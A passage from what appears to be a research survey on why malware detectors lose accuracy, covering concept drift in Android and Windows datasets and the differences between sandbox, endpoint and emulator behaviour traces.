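They collected about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 benign Android apps from 2015 to 2021 and extracted the same kind of static features as Drebin. They then compared three versions of a small neural network. They trained the first on apps from the first three months of 2015 and never updated it. They retrained the other two every month on the latest three months of apps, with correct labels. For one of these, they also selected a new set of 20,000 features each month, while the other kept the 20,000 selected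 in early 2015.

The network that never changed got steadily worse, which is consistent with the drift view. Both retrained networks kept high scores, which were almost the same over time. By the end of 2021 the apps had introduced about 3.5 million features that were absent in early 2015, and only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still occurred in any recent app. Those 2,100 were still enough for the retrained network with the old features to keep up with the other. In the later years it even did slightly better, perhaps because updates to the other network kept adding features that were useful only briefly.

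Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, where the number of distinct strings, such as the names of imported functions, grew from 4.4 million to 20.7 million. The unchanged model's F1 dropped by 17% at the start of 2018, but the Windows data is a less convincing measure of natural drift because the dataset's creators had deliberately added harder malware for that year.

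The researchers conclude that data-space drift is the main cause of decay. Their experiment shows something narrower, that retraining can repair a detector without new features, and this result depended on correct labels. When they tested DroidEvolver, which updates itself using its own predictions as labels, adding new features did improve the score. All the features were static, so it is unclear whether a fixed list of words from sandbox reports would last as long.

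### Tracing drift to families

A change in frequencies can come from a few malware families that suddenly become common. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023), Chow, Kan and colleagues looked for such families in another Android collection, covering 2014 to 2018. They studied the five largest of its 177 families.

Their method compares an ordinary detector, trained on the first six months of data, with an "oracle" that also trains on later apps. For each later month, the oracle's training data includes half of that month's apps, and both detectors are tested on the other half. If the oracle does much better, that month's apps must contain something the ordinary detector hadn't learned. The researchers can then check which families account for the difference.

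They first tested whether benign apps contribute to the decay by giving a second oracle each month's malware but no new benign apps. It did almost as well as the full oracle, so changes in benign apps had little effect.

Most of the loss came from two families, Dnotua and Airpush. Dnotua was absent from the first six months and became common around the 31st month of testing. When the team added early Dnotua samples to the training data, detection improved greatly for the rest of the period. The decisive features were unremarkable. The googletagmanager.com address occurs in 89% of Dnotua apps and 39% of benign ones, and its average weight was 0.7 in the ordinary detector and 41.7 in the oracle.

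This detail connects the study to Chen and colleagues' result. The original detector already had the address as a feature, but training had given it little weight. New malware can therefore cause a large drop in performance without introducing new features, and retraining on the existing features can correct it.

Airpush was a different problem, because the training data did include it. Its apps changed, and features that mattered in later months, such as the address market.android.com, had not been among the most important at the start. To measure this kind of change, the team trained a separate detector on each family's early samples and tested it on that family's later ones.

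| Family | Later samples detected |
|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% |
| Dnotua | 99% |
| Dowgin | 84% |
| Airpush | 51% |
| Kuguo | 37% |

Some families therefore hardly changed in years. The low figure for Kuguo needs care, because a detector trained only on Dowgin caught 94% of the Kuguo samples. Later Kuguo apps were evidently easy to recognise with the right training examples, even if Kuguo's own early samples were not the right ones.

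Chow and colleagues warn that their method explains drift in a dataset, and that some of this drift may come from how people collected the apps. If a download service happened to collect many Dnotua apps in one month, a detector's score would fall even if those apps had not become more common on phones in use. They also analyse only five families, which leaves out any contribution to drift from the 172 smaller ones.

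### Evidence from behavioural reports

Alruhaily and colleagues tested the drift view on sandbox reports, and their results fit it poorly. They collected 956 benign Windows programs and 5,410 malicious ones from about 200 families, discovered from 1997 to 2015. They ran each program for two minutes on Windows XP in Cuckoo, a free sandbox. Both detectors used the Windows functions each program called as features, and one also used pairs of consecutive calls.

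Because malware outnumbered benign programs, the team trained 100 classifiers on balanced subsets and combined their votes. In a separate test, this reduced the false-positive rate from 29% to 7%. They then trained on malware discovered up to 2006 and tested on each year from 2007 to 2014. They scored each test by the geometric mean of the share of malware caught and the share of benign programs passed. The score dipped slightly after the first year but mostly stayed above 80%, and it had no lasting relation to the age of the training data.

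The failures were concentrated in single variants, which are slightly modified versions within a family. The table shows, for some variants, how many samples a support vector machine caught after training on malware from before 2007.

| Variant | Discovered | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sality.X | January 2007 | 96% |
| Sality.AB | January 2008 | 2% |
| Sality.AE | April 2008 | 93% |
| Pilleuz!gen19 | January 2011 | 97% |
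| Pilleuz!gen21 | March 2011 | 28% |
| Pilleuz!gen30 | February 2012 | 100% |

Age doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the newer Pilleuz!gen30 was no harder to detect than Pilleuz!gen21. Alruhaily and colleagues found in the reports that Sality.AB and Pilleuz!gen21 had ended their own processes without doing anything noticeable. The programs may have recognised the virtual machine or expected a start-up instruction that the sandbox didn't give. Some files were broken. Symantec, the antivirus company whose names and dates the study used, describes a third variant, Sality!dam, as too corrupted to run, so failing to detect it wouldn't harm a user.

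Only one group, Trojan.Gen, was hard to detect as a whole. Symantec uses this label for varied malware without a more specific definition, and the support vector machine caught between 42% and 62% of its variants. Samples of an ordinary family followed two or three paths through the team's decision trees, while Trojan.Gen samples followed about 15. This kind of generic malware is hard to detect because it is so varied, regardless of when it appeared.

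The study is a counterexample to the idea that every detector decays steadily, but it has several weaknesses. The benign programs came mainly from fresh Windows installations and official websites, and the team didn't sort them by year, so the test could not show whether new benign software would cause more false alarms. The team dated each malware sample by when Symantec discovered its family or variant, so individual samples may be much newer than their dates suggest. The team also ran old malware years after its release, when many of the servers it needed had probably gone offline, which could make samples from different years behave more alike.

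Singh and colleagues reported a similar stability in 2012. They unpacked more than 3,500 samples of three Windows families, collected over five years, and counted pairs of consecutive machine instructions. The counts barely drifted, and retraining a classifier hardly improved it. The researchers suggest that the malware's developers kept changing the packing but left the malicious code largely alone. The features were static, and three families are too few to generalise from, but the result is a reason to expect behaviour to change more slowly than files do.

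In *Android malware concept drift using system calls*, Guerra-Manzanares, Luckner and Bahsi studied drift in the requests that running Android apps make to the core of the operating system. Guerra-Manzanares also helped to build KronoDroid, a collection of timestamped apps with both static and dynamic features. Mishra and Stamp, in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), used KronoDroid to test a detector that retrains only when groups of similar apps change noticeably. It needed about 40% fewer models than retraining on a fixed schedule, and its accuracy was within 0.5% of what the fixed schedule achieved. Long stretches of the data must therefore have contained little drift that affected accuracy.

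### LAMDA and twelve years of Android apps

Most of the measurements above end in 2021 or earlier. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) extends the record to 2025 with more than a million Android apps, about 37% of them malicious. The malware includes 1,380 named families and another 150,000 samples that fit no family. The collection starts in 2013 and omits 2015 because the source archive had no usable entries for that year.

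The researchers trained four standard classifiers on static features of apps from 2013 and 2014, and held back the last month of each year to measure normal performance. They then tested the models on apps from later years without retraining them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and had the highest F1 on the held-back months.

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
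|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The researchers found few malicious apps for 2017 and for 2023 to 2025, which affects F1 in those years. The share of malware the old model missed is a more reliable measure, and it rose from under 2% to 64%, while false alarms became rarer. This agrees with Chow and colleagues' finding that benign software contributes little to the decay.

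The averages include large differences between years. For 2016 and 2017, the standard deviation of F1 was 28 points. The size of the drop also depends on the dataset. On API Graph, an older dataset, LightGBM trained on apps from 2012 scored 86.0 on apps from 2013 and still scored 68.2 on apps from 2015 to 2018. No security company would use a model from 2014 in 2025, so LAMDA measures how much malware changes over a decade more than how badly a maintained product performs.

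### EXE-Bench and Windows programs

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest recent comparison for Windows. They trained 30 static detectors on about 600,000 programs from 2017 or earlier. They tested each detector on other programs from the same collection, then on a second collection of programs from January 2019 to April 2022. Selected results show that performance on the first test is a poor predictor of performance on the second.

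| Detector | What it reads | F1 at deployment | F1 on 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | Features designed by experts | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| NGramConv | Raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| BBDnn | Raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| MalConv | Raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| ResNet18 | The file as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 |

MalConv matched the best detector at deployment but lost more than twice as much performance afterwards. The choice of features therefore affects how well a detector performs over time. Ponte and colleagues suggest that file headers, which include the list of functions a program imports, change less than the rest of the file, so models that give them more weight stay effective for longer.

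The scores of the six best detectors rose and fell from one four-month period to the next rather than declining steadily. Inaccurate dates may explain some of this movement. The researchers had to rely on the creation date stored in each program, which malware writers can forge. VirusTotal had records for only a third of the programs, and 45% of those had a first-submission date after the collection was supposedly complete.

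Ponte and colleagues also object to the area-under-time score because it ignores the number of samples in each period. They propose an average that weights each period's F1 by its number of programs. Suppose the four months in the earlier example had 1,000, 1,000, 100 and 1,000 programs. The bad third month would count for little, and the score would be (900 + 800 + 50 + 600) / 3,100 = 0.76 instead of 0.68. This weighting reduces the effect of a fluke in a small sample, but it also makes each month's influence depend on how many programs the collectors happened to gather. In Ponte and colleagues' data, the first four months of 2022 supply 18,864 of the 43,504 dated programs, so that period has 43% of the weight in each detector's score.

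The fall from 0.99 to 0.78 is only a rough measure of drift, because the deployment test used a random split and the later programs came from a different source as well as a different time. EXE-Bench also leaves out detectors that use sandbox reports, because running so many programs would take too many resources.

### Drift within single families in 2026

Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, examined the six largest Windows families in the EMBER2024 dataset. For each family, they trained a small decision tree on two months of data to tell its members from benign files, then tested it on the next two months. They repeated this across the whole dataset, so no tree was more than a few months old when tested.

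Accuracy settled at around 98% for the xmrig, berbew, expiro and cosmu families, but for wacatac it dropped to 60% in the middle of the year despite regular retraining. A detector can therefore fail on one common family while still working almost perfectly on others, and an average over all malware would hide the failure.

The researchers also looked for an early warning of falling accuracy that doesn't require new labels for the next batch of files. They measured how much the rules in the trees changed from one two-month period to the next and tested whether a large change preceded a fall in accuracy. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the next change in accuracy for wacatac but −0.85 for cosmu. The warning was more consistent for trees that distinguished between two malware families, with an average correlation of 0.42 for the best measure. It was weaker when the periods were shortened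 to two weeks, which suggests that changes within these families build up over months.

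## The view that sandbox records differ from what happens on real computers

A program may behave differently in a sandbox than on somebody's computer, so a detector trained in a sandbox can fail on its first day of use, whereas drift takes months or years to weaken one. On this view, a classifier trained on sandbox reports partly learns how that sandbox is set up, which doesn't help it anywhere else.

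The best evidence is from Windows and includes the study in which detection fell to about 17% on real computers. Detection fell partly because the sandbox and endpoint traces came from different programs. But when researchers compared traces of the same malware families, the sandbox and endpoint records still differed considerably.

### How much one program varies between computers

Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, measured how programs' behavior varies on real computers, using data from an antivirus vendor. The vendor's software records the actions of programs that its earlier checks can't classify as safe or malicious. During 2018 it collected 7.6 million of these records from 5.4 million Windows computers in 113 countries, with their owners' consent. A year later, the team used VirusTotal to identify 2,424 of the programs as malware, 22,443 as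 benign and 1,621 as potentially unwanted programs, a category that includes adware. Each program had run on at least ten computers.

A trace in this collection lists actions, such as creating a file, and their parameters, such as the file's name. The team used the interquartile range to measure how much the number of actions varied across all runs of a program. They sorted the counts and subtracted the value a quarter of the way up the list from the value three quarters of the way up.

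A few odd runs have little effect on the interquartile range. AutoPico, a tool for pirating Windows, created four files in 52 of its 62 runs, two files in six runs and between 17 and 20 in the other four. Its interquartile range is zero because the middle half of the runs all created four files. The standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, is 3.67, mainly because of the four runs that created 17 or more files.

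For parameters the team used the Jaccard index, which is the number of values that two sets share divided by the number of different values in both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose `invoice.exe` creates `upd.exe` and `log.txt` on one computer, but `upd.exe` and `a7f3.tmp` on another. The two traces share one of three distinct file names, so their Jaccard index is 1/3. The index ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

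The table gives the median interquartile range for each group of programs, using only runs within one week of each other.

| Action | Malware | Potentially unwanted | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 59 | 19.25 | 8 |
| Creating files | 33.9 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Changing registry entries | 7.5 | 3 | 1 |

Avllazagaj and colleagues summarise the result as six times more variation in malware than in benign programs, and fifteen times more for file creation. The medians in their table give ratios of about 7 and 19, and an appendix lists the median for all malware actions as 39 instead of 59, which would make the first ratio about 5. The difference is large with any of these figures. Among traces with at least one new file, malware created 25 on average and benign programs 27, so the difference doesn't arise simply because malware creates more files.

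Malware can behave differently depending on the Windows version and the user's rights, as a sample of the Ramnit worm did. On Windows 7, if the user has no administrator rights, Ramnit tries to obtain them by a method that creates many mutexes, which are markers that programs use to coordinate access to a shared resource. It skips this step on other versions of Windows or when it already has administrator rights. The interquartile range of its mutex count was 34, which is the number of extra mutexes the method creates. Many sandboxes run Windows 7, so a detector trained on their reports could learn to recognise Ramnit by mutexes that never appear on many infected computers.

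The parameters varied even more. For every type except file extensions, the Jaccard index across computers was zero, so no complete file name, registry key or command appeared in all of a program's traces. This measure is strict, because one unusual run among hundreds is enough to produce a zero, and benign programs also scored zero.

Benign programs and malware differed more clearly when the team compared runs on the same computer one week apart. For malware, the median index was zero for both file names and the paths of changed registry keys. For benign programs, it was 0.5 for file names and 1 for registry key paths. Benign programs therefore vary between computers but change little on the same computer, while malware often varies in both cases.

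Some of the variation comes from file names that mix random parts, such as the name of a temporary folder, with parts that stay the same. Avllazagaj and colleagues split the file names into parts and used those from a single trace to try to recognise the same malware sample on other computers. This worked for 82% of the other traces on average. With traces from three computers the figure was about 90%, and using more than four added little. They therefore advise analysts to run each sample on at least three virtual machines with different configurations, and on seven if they need the file paths. They also suggest running it again after about three weeks, because some malware changes when its remote servers change.

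This variation also affects family attribution. The team took four traces of each malware sample, all from different computers, and grouped the traces by similarity. For a third of the samples, the four traces fell into more than one group. A study with one trace per sample could not have revealed this problem.

### Training in a sandbox and testing on endpoints

All those traces came from users' computers. Kaya and colleagues added sandbox traces from the same period and tested whether a detector trained on one kind would work on the other.

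Their endpoint data is part of the same vendor's collection, with about a million traces from January to July 2018 covering 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs. For the sandbox data, the team used the archived HABO and VirusTotal reports described earlier and discarded any made more than six months after the program first appeared.

The three sources recorded different events in different formats. The team kept six types of action that all three recorded:

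- creating a file
- creating a registry key
- deleting a registry key
- creating a process
- injecting code into a process
- creating a mutex

They then removed capital letters and punctuation from the names. They replaced values such as file hashes and hardware addresses with general markers so a model could not memorise them. Finally, they split each file path into its parts and kept the 10,000 most frequent parts in the training data.

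The common format removes information, but this did little harm. A model trained on fuller HABO reports caught 97.8% of malware in other HABO reports, compared with 95.0% for a model trained on the common format. On reports from VirusTotal's sandbox, the model trained on fuller reports caught less malware, 53.4% compared with 60.7%. The extra detail evidently helped mainly within the sandbox it came from.

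Programs first seen before 1 April 2018 went into the training data and later ones into the test data. The endpoint test set contained about 400 malicious and 8,100 benign programs. The team trained three types of neural network, each based on a published design:

- The MalDy-style model keeps MalDy's feature hashing, with pairs of consecutive words and 16,384 positions, but has a neural network in place of the voting ensemble.
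- The model based on Neurlux (2019) reads the trace as a sequence. It combines convolution, which finds short patterns, with attention, which relates distant parts of the sequence to each other.
- The model based on Nebula (2023) also reads a sequence but relies on attention alone.

A program in the endpoint data could have hundreds of traces, while each sandbox supplied one. To make the results comparable, the team picked one endpoint trace at random for each program from the first 24 hours after it appeared. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the detection rates.

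### Detection rates within and between environments

The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR, in percent, for each combination of training and test data. Each figure is the average of the 20 best models on the test data in that row.

| Trained on | Tested on | MalDy-style | Neurlux-style | Nebula-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HABO | HABO | 95.0 | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| HABO | VirusTotal sandbox | 70.4 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
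| HABO | Endpoints | 16.7 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| VirusTotal sandbox | VirusTotal sandbox | 92.6 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| VirusTotal sandbox | HABO | 48.5 | 31.8 | 32.7 |
| VirusTotal sandbox | Endpoints | 17.3 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5 | 43.5 | 42.8 |

A detection rate of 17% is far better than guessing but of little practical use. In the endpoint test, the detector would flag about 70 of the 400 malicious programs, along with 81 harmless ones. The more elaborate networks did worse than the MalDy-style model, and training that model on reports from both sandboxes raised its rate only to 17.5%.

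The figures are also optimistic for a developer without endpoint data, who has to choose among models by their sandbox scores. When the team chose MalDy-style models by their scores on the training sandbox, the endpoint rate was 11.2% for models trained on HABO and 7.5% for those trained on VirusTotal's sandbox. Among the models trained on VirusTotal's sandbox, those that scored higher there tended to do worse on endpoints, with a rank correlation of −0.46. Their scores on HABO, which was not used to train them, were a better guide to endpoint performance, with a correlation of 0.39.

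Moving a classifier from one sandbox to another could reduce detection almost as much as moving it to an endpoint. The models trained on VirusTotal's sandbox traces and chosen by their scores on that sandbox caught 92.6% of malware there but only 17.6% in HABO's traces. Kaya and colleagues stress that the loss is smaller between sandboxes than between a sandbox and an endpoint. That holds for all their averages, but for these models the loss was only ten percentage points smaller.

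Detectors trained on endpoint traces can also do badly on sandbox traces. Kaya, Chen and colleagues run a public leaderboard for other researchers' detectors, tested on the endpoint data. It lists an endpoint-trained model that caught 49.5% of malware on endpoints but only 9.0% in sandbox traces from HABO and 20.9% in those from VirusTotal. If sandbox traces were just easier to classify than endpoint traces, this model should have done better on them.

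The fall from 95% to 17% reflects a change in the samples as well as the environment. The sandbox collections contained malware of every kind, while the endpoint collection contained only programs that had passed a vendor's earlier checks. When the team gave the HABO test set the same mix of families as the endpoint set, the detection rate dropped to about 63% in the same environment (see the section on the choice of samples).

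### Traces from one sandbox resemble each other

To find out what the environment contributes, the team compared traces of the same malware families, and of software from the same publishers, across environments. They used the normalised compression distance, for which *C*(*x*) is the size of trace *x* after compression and *xy* is the two traces joined together:

distance = [ *C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)) ] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

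A compression program saves space when material repeats, so two similar traces compressed together take up little more space than one alone. If two traces compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together, their distance is (150 − 100) / 120, or 0.42. The distance is close to 0 for nearly identical traces and close to 1 for unrelated ones.

The table gives average distances for WannaCry (ransomware), Emotet (which steals banking data) and Khalesi (which steals other information). The benign programs come from the makers of the Opera browser and the Roblox game platform. "VT" stands for VirusTotal's sandbox.

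| Traces from | HABO and HABO | VT and VT | Two endpoints | HABO and VT | HABO and endpoint | VT and endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Emotet | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Khalesi | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Opera | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Roblox | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

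Traces from a single sandbox are usually similar, especially for benign software. A large collection of WannaCry reports from one sandbox therefore contains less variety than its size suggests. A model can fit these reports closely without having been trained on much of what WannaCry does elsewhere. Emotet is an exception because its traces from the HABO sandbox differed from each other almost as much as its endpoint traces did.

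The last column is less unfavourable to sandboxes than the detection rates are. Traces from VirusTotal's sandbox were only 0.03 to 0.09 further from endpoint traces than endpoint traces were from each other. The sandbox's main weakness as a source of training data is that all its traces come from the same computer. HABO's malware traces were further from the endpoint traces, particularly for WannaCry.

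Opera and Roblox traces varied more between endpoints than the malware traces did. This seems to conflict with the results of Avllazagaj and colleagues, but the two studies used different measures. The compression distance compares the text of traces from several programs by one publisher, while the interquartile range measures how much the number of actions by a single program varies. The parameters of benign programs also differed between computers in their earlier study.

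Distance from the training data affected the detector's scores. A model trained on HABO traces gave Emotet traces from endpoints a score of about 90% when their average distance from Emotet's HABO traces was 0.60, and about 60% when it was 0.75. Scores also varied between traces of the same program. Even in a model trained on endpoints, the standard deviation was 9.9 percentage points for malware, compared with 5.6 for benign programs, so a detector may catch a sample on one computer and miss it on another.

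### Software found in only one sandbox

Some differences between environments can mislead a classifier. Kaya and colleagues believe that the operators of VirusTotal's sandbox installed Spotify to make the sandbox look like an ordinary American computer. File infectors, which are malicious programs that attach their code to other programs, attacked Spotify when they ran there, so its name appeared in their traces.

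The name then perfectly predicted malware, but only in that sandbox. The team found more than 100 such sandbox artefacts. The table shows how many programs in each training set had one of four names in their traces, and whether those programs were malicious.

| Name in the trace | HABO | VirusTotal sandbox | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SogouExplorer (web browser) | 9.0%, all malware | none | 0.2%, no malware |
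| PersonalBankPortal (banking program) | 3.3%, all malware | none | none |
| Spotify | 0.1%, no malware | 3.0%, all malware | 0.2%, no malware |
| Python (programming language) | none | 3.1%, all malware | 0.1%, no malware |

If a learning algorithm adopts the rule that "Spotify" means a program is malware, the rule makes no errors on the training data. On users' computers, the same rule would flag only harmless programs in this collection. It can also keep the algorithm from learning more useful signs of malware, because once an artefact is enough to identify a malicious sample, learning other signs does little to reduce the training error.

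The banking program shows how good practice in malware analysis can produce bad training data. It comes from a Chinese bank, and the team thinks HABO's operators installed it as bait, so that malware aimed at bank customers would display its malicious behavior. This helps an analyst who studies one sample, but in a classifier's training data it links a whole class of malware to a program that hardly any endpoint has.

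These counts show that the shortcuts were available and highly predictive, but not how much of the lost accuracy they cause. *Trident* (2026), a later paper that uses language models and behavioural features to detect malware, nevertheless cites such spurious correlations to explain why earlier models failed to generalise to real-world data.

### Evasive malware and short traces

Evasive malware checks for a sandbox before it does any harm. Estimates of how common it is depend on what researchers count. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, ran more than 180,000 Windows programs and found that more than 40% of the malware samples from 2020 used at least one known evasive technique, up from about 30% in 2016. Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows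 malware*, examined 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019 and reported a slight increase of 12% over the decade. Kaya and colleagues cite this study for an estimate that 40% to 80% of all malware is evasive.

Küchler and colleagues report a much lower figure from a 2014 Symantec experiment, in which 18% of samples would not run in a virtual machine. The figures are compatible, because a program can contain a check for sandboxes and still run normally if the check doesn't detect one. Maffia and colleagues also found that benign programs commonly use four of the supposed evasion techniques for legitimate purposes. The share of malware that hides from a given sandbox is therefore probably smaller than the share that contains a check.

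Malware can use evasion to hide much of its behaviour from sandboxes. In *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) tested a system for countering evasion on 334 samples. The system exposed hidden behaviour and produced 47% more family classifications than existing platforms.

Evasion affects training data because researchers label each program and apply that label to all its traces. If a malicious program stops at once, its nearly empty report still goes into the training set as an example of malware. Kaya and colleagues checked this with WannaCry, whose signs of infection are well documented. About 10% of its HABO reports contained none of these signs, compared with 2.3% of its endpoint traces. A program can fail for other reasons, such as a missing server, so some of these cases may not be evasion.

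A model can learn from enough such reports to treat a short trace as a sign of malware. The model trained on HABO gave its highest scores to the shortest traces. This worked well on HABO's test data, where most of the very short traces came from malware. On endpoints, short traces were no more likely than others to be malicious. About 20% of endpoint traces had fewer than ten actions, and the model caught 15% of the malware among them, compared with 20% overall.

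The team also looked for the effect in 30 malware families that appeared in both environments. They treated a family as probably evasive if its HABO traces contained fewer registry actions than its endpoint traces, which was true of nine families.

| Families | Caught in HABO traces | Caught in endpoint traces |
|---|---|---|
| 9 probably evasive | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| 21 probably not evasive | 83.0% | 23.3% |

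In the sandbox, evasive malware was easier to catch, which fits the explanation that the model uses short traces as a clue. That comparison used about 2,900 samples in each group. The small difference on endpoints is much weaker evidence because the evasive group had only 49 endpoint samples, so a difference of three percentage points amounts to one or two programs. The test for evasion is also crude, since a family may do less in a sandbox for other reasons.

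### Missing users and the length of a run

Many programs do little until a user clicks something. RobloxLauncher, a benign program that opens the Roblox game platform, left two kinds of trace on endpoints. In one, it downloaded many images and sounds, presumably to update the game. In the other, it created some temporary files and started a new process, presumably the game itself.

VirusTotal's sandbox recorded similar downloads by the game launcher. HABO recorded only a single log file, probably because the launcher had no internet access there. Neither sandbox recorded the launcher starting the game, which is its purpose, so a detector trained on these reports would have no examples of this ordinary use before it was deployed on customers' computers. OperaPatcher, which updates the Opera browser without user input, behaved almost the same in both sandboxes as on endpoints.

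Running malware in a sandbox for longer doesn't make up for the lack of a user, and it otherwise adds little to the record. Küchler and colleagues ran each of 100,000 programs for up to 15 minutes and excluded about a tenth that did almost nothing. Over half of the remaining malware finished within a minute, and 81% finished within ten minutes. Programs that kept running sent requests to the operating system at a steady rate, but mostly by repeating code that had already run.

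The team then trained a classifier on the requests from different parts of the run, using 6,000 malicious and 1,500 benign programs that had all run for at least five minutes.

| Part of the run | AUC |
|---|---|
| First minute | 0.968 |
| First two minutes | 0.967 |
| First five minutes | 0.965 |
| First ten minutes | 0.966 |
| Second minute only | 0.910 |
| Fifth minute only | 0.910 |

The first minute was the most informative, and running samples for longer did not improve the result. On another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, two minutes were slightly better than one (0.955 against 0.950). Küchler and colleagues recommend two minutes for most purposes, adjusted for the speed of the sandbox. Studies of network traffic may need longer. In an earlier experiment that Küchler and colleagues cite, samples that ran for an hour contacted only 23.6% of their servers in the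 first five minutes.

The training and test programs behind this result ran in the same sandbox and belonged to the same families, so it can't show whether two minutes in a sandbox are enough to recognise a program on an endpoint. But the length of the run probably doesn't explain much of the gap that Kaya and colleagues found, because 82% of their endpoint traces came from runs of less than 90 seconds.

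The Blackmoon family, which targets bank customers, shows that the software on a sandbox can matter more than how long a sample runs. Blackmoon samples look for particular programs to inject code into, and they exit if none is running. The sandbox that Küchler and colleagues used had none of these programs, so the samples stopped early. Running them for another ten minutes would have changed nothing, but a machine with the right software would have produced a different report. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) also notes that a sandbox would need several runs to explore a program's different paths, which often takes more time than is available.

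### Objections to the endpoint study

The endpoint data dates from 2018, and more than half of the computers in the wider collection ran Windows 7. Kaya and colleagues reply that they studied the gap between two environments, not that year's threats. Recent work supports this reply. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) found that software can still distinguish seven current sandboxes from real machines. Researchers also still rely on sandboxes. The classifier in *What Malware Actually Does* (November 2026) was trained and evaluated on sandbox data alone. The exact rate of 17% is less certain, since both sandboxes and malware have changed and the leaderboard lists no results from other teams.

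All the endpoint traces also came from one antivirus vendor, whose earlier checks determined which malware reached the behavioural stage. Another vendor's checks would have let different families through. The computers belonged to companies and private users in more than 100 countries, so the results are unlikely to be purely local, but the malware was still selected by one vendor's checks.

The small number of malicious programs is less of a problem for the main result. With about 400 in the test set, chance would move a rate of 17% by roughly four percentage points in either direction, far less than the gap of almost 80 points. The small number matters more for the endpoint-trained models, which were trained on only about 500 malicious programs. In a separate experiment, their detection rate rose from 35% with a quarter of the training data to 41% with half and 46% with all of it. Kaya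 and colleagues doubt that more data would bring the rate up to the sandbox level. But each doubling added five or six points, so a vendor with a much larger collection could probably exceed 49%.

The team also had too little endpoint malware to set some aside for choosing models, so they picked the best models by their scores on the test data. This normally inflates results, but here it strengthens the conclusion, because the sandbox-trained models did badly even with this advantage.

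The study leaves out network activity because the vendor did not record it. The team expects this to make little difference, since other detectors have scored well without it. But those scores came from sandboxes, and a product that also monitors network connections might do better on endpoints than these models did.

The hardest objection to answer is that a detector might learn much more from traces produced by a sandbox with more typical software, several versions of Windows and convincing user input. Kaya and colleagues accept this possibility, but they could not vary the configurations of the HABO and VirusTotal sandboxes, which are unpublished. Nor could they test it on their own samples, which no longer behave as they did in 2018.

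## Whether Android emulators and real phones show the same behaviour

Much of the training data for Android detectors comes from DroidBox and similar emulators, but the detectors have to work on phones. If the gap between sandboxes and real machines weakens Windows detectors, as the endpoint results suggest, it should weaken Android detectors too. Researchers can check this by running the same app on an emulator and a phone.

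The same app often leaves a different trace on different devices, especially in its system calls (the requests a running program makes to the core of the operating system). Guerra-Manzanares and Välbe, in *Cross-device behavioral consistency* (2022), found that detectors did significantly worse when the training and test data came from different devices. Other teams trained a new detector for each device and mostly found small differences in accuracy. Those experiments compare emulators and phones as sources of training data, but don't test whether a detector trained on an emulator works on a phone.

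### What an emulator leaves out

A real phone has motion sensors, a GPS receiver, a SIM card, accounts and an owner who uses it, and an emulator imitates only some of these. Alzaylaee, Yerima and Sezer (2017), in *EMULATOR vs REAL PHONE*, point out that an emulator may report an identification number of all zeros, which no real phone has. Malware that checks this number may recognise the emulator and do little, leaving a nearly empty report.

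Researchers can fill some of the gaps by hand. Alzaylaee and colleagues added contacts, pictures and documents to their emulator and changed its default identification numbers. Accounts can be harder to add. Välbe (2021), in *Benchmarking of Android Applications' System Calls Behavior*, logged in to Google on three phones but couldn't on copies of them in Google's Android Studio emulator, because the system images lacked Google Play Services.

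The Android version also determines which apps can run. DroidBox's instructions are for Android 4.1.2, and an app that requires a later version won't install on it. In *A Family of Droids* (Onwuzurike, Almeida and colleagues, 2018), 42 of 5,417 apps failed to install for this reason on a virtual phone running Android 4.4.2. Of those, 36 were benign, so an outdated emulator may exclude more harmless apps than malware from a collection. It also can't record newer behaviour. Since Android 6.0, an app can ask for a permission while it is running, but a DroidBox report from Android 4.1.2 can't show what the app does if the user refuses.

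Newer versions cause different problems with old apps, so no single version suits a collection that covers ten years. Android 10 shows a list of permissions before it first starts an app written for Android 5.1 or earlier. Nine of the 16 apps in Välbe's experiment stopped at this screen until someone pressed "Continue".

### The same apps on an emulator and a phone

Alzaylaee and colleagues ran 1,222 malicious apps from Malgenome and 1,222 benign apps from McAfee on both an emulator and a real phone. The emulator resembled DroidBox, since it ran Android 4.1.2 and logged function calls with APIMonitor, a tool from the DroidBox project. The phone was an Elephone P6000 with Android 5.0 and a SIM card with credit for calls and data. Each app ran for five minutes on each device while a program sent it thousands of random taps and swipes.

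| | Ran on the emulator | Ran on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps | 939 (77%) | 1,205 (99%) |
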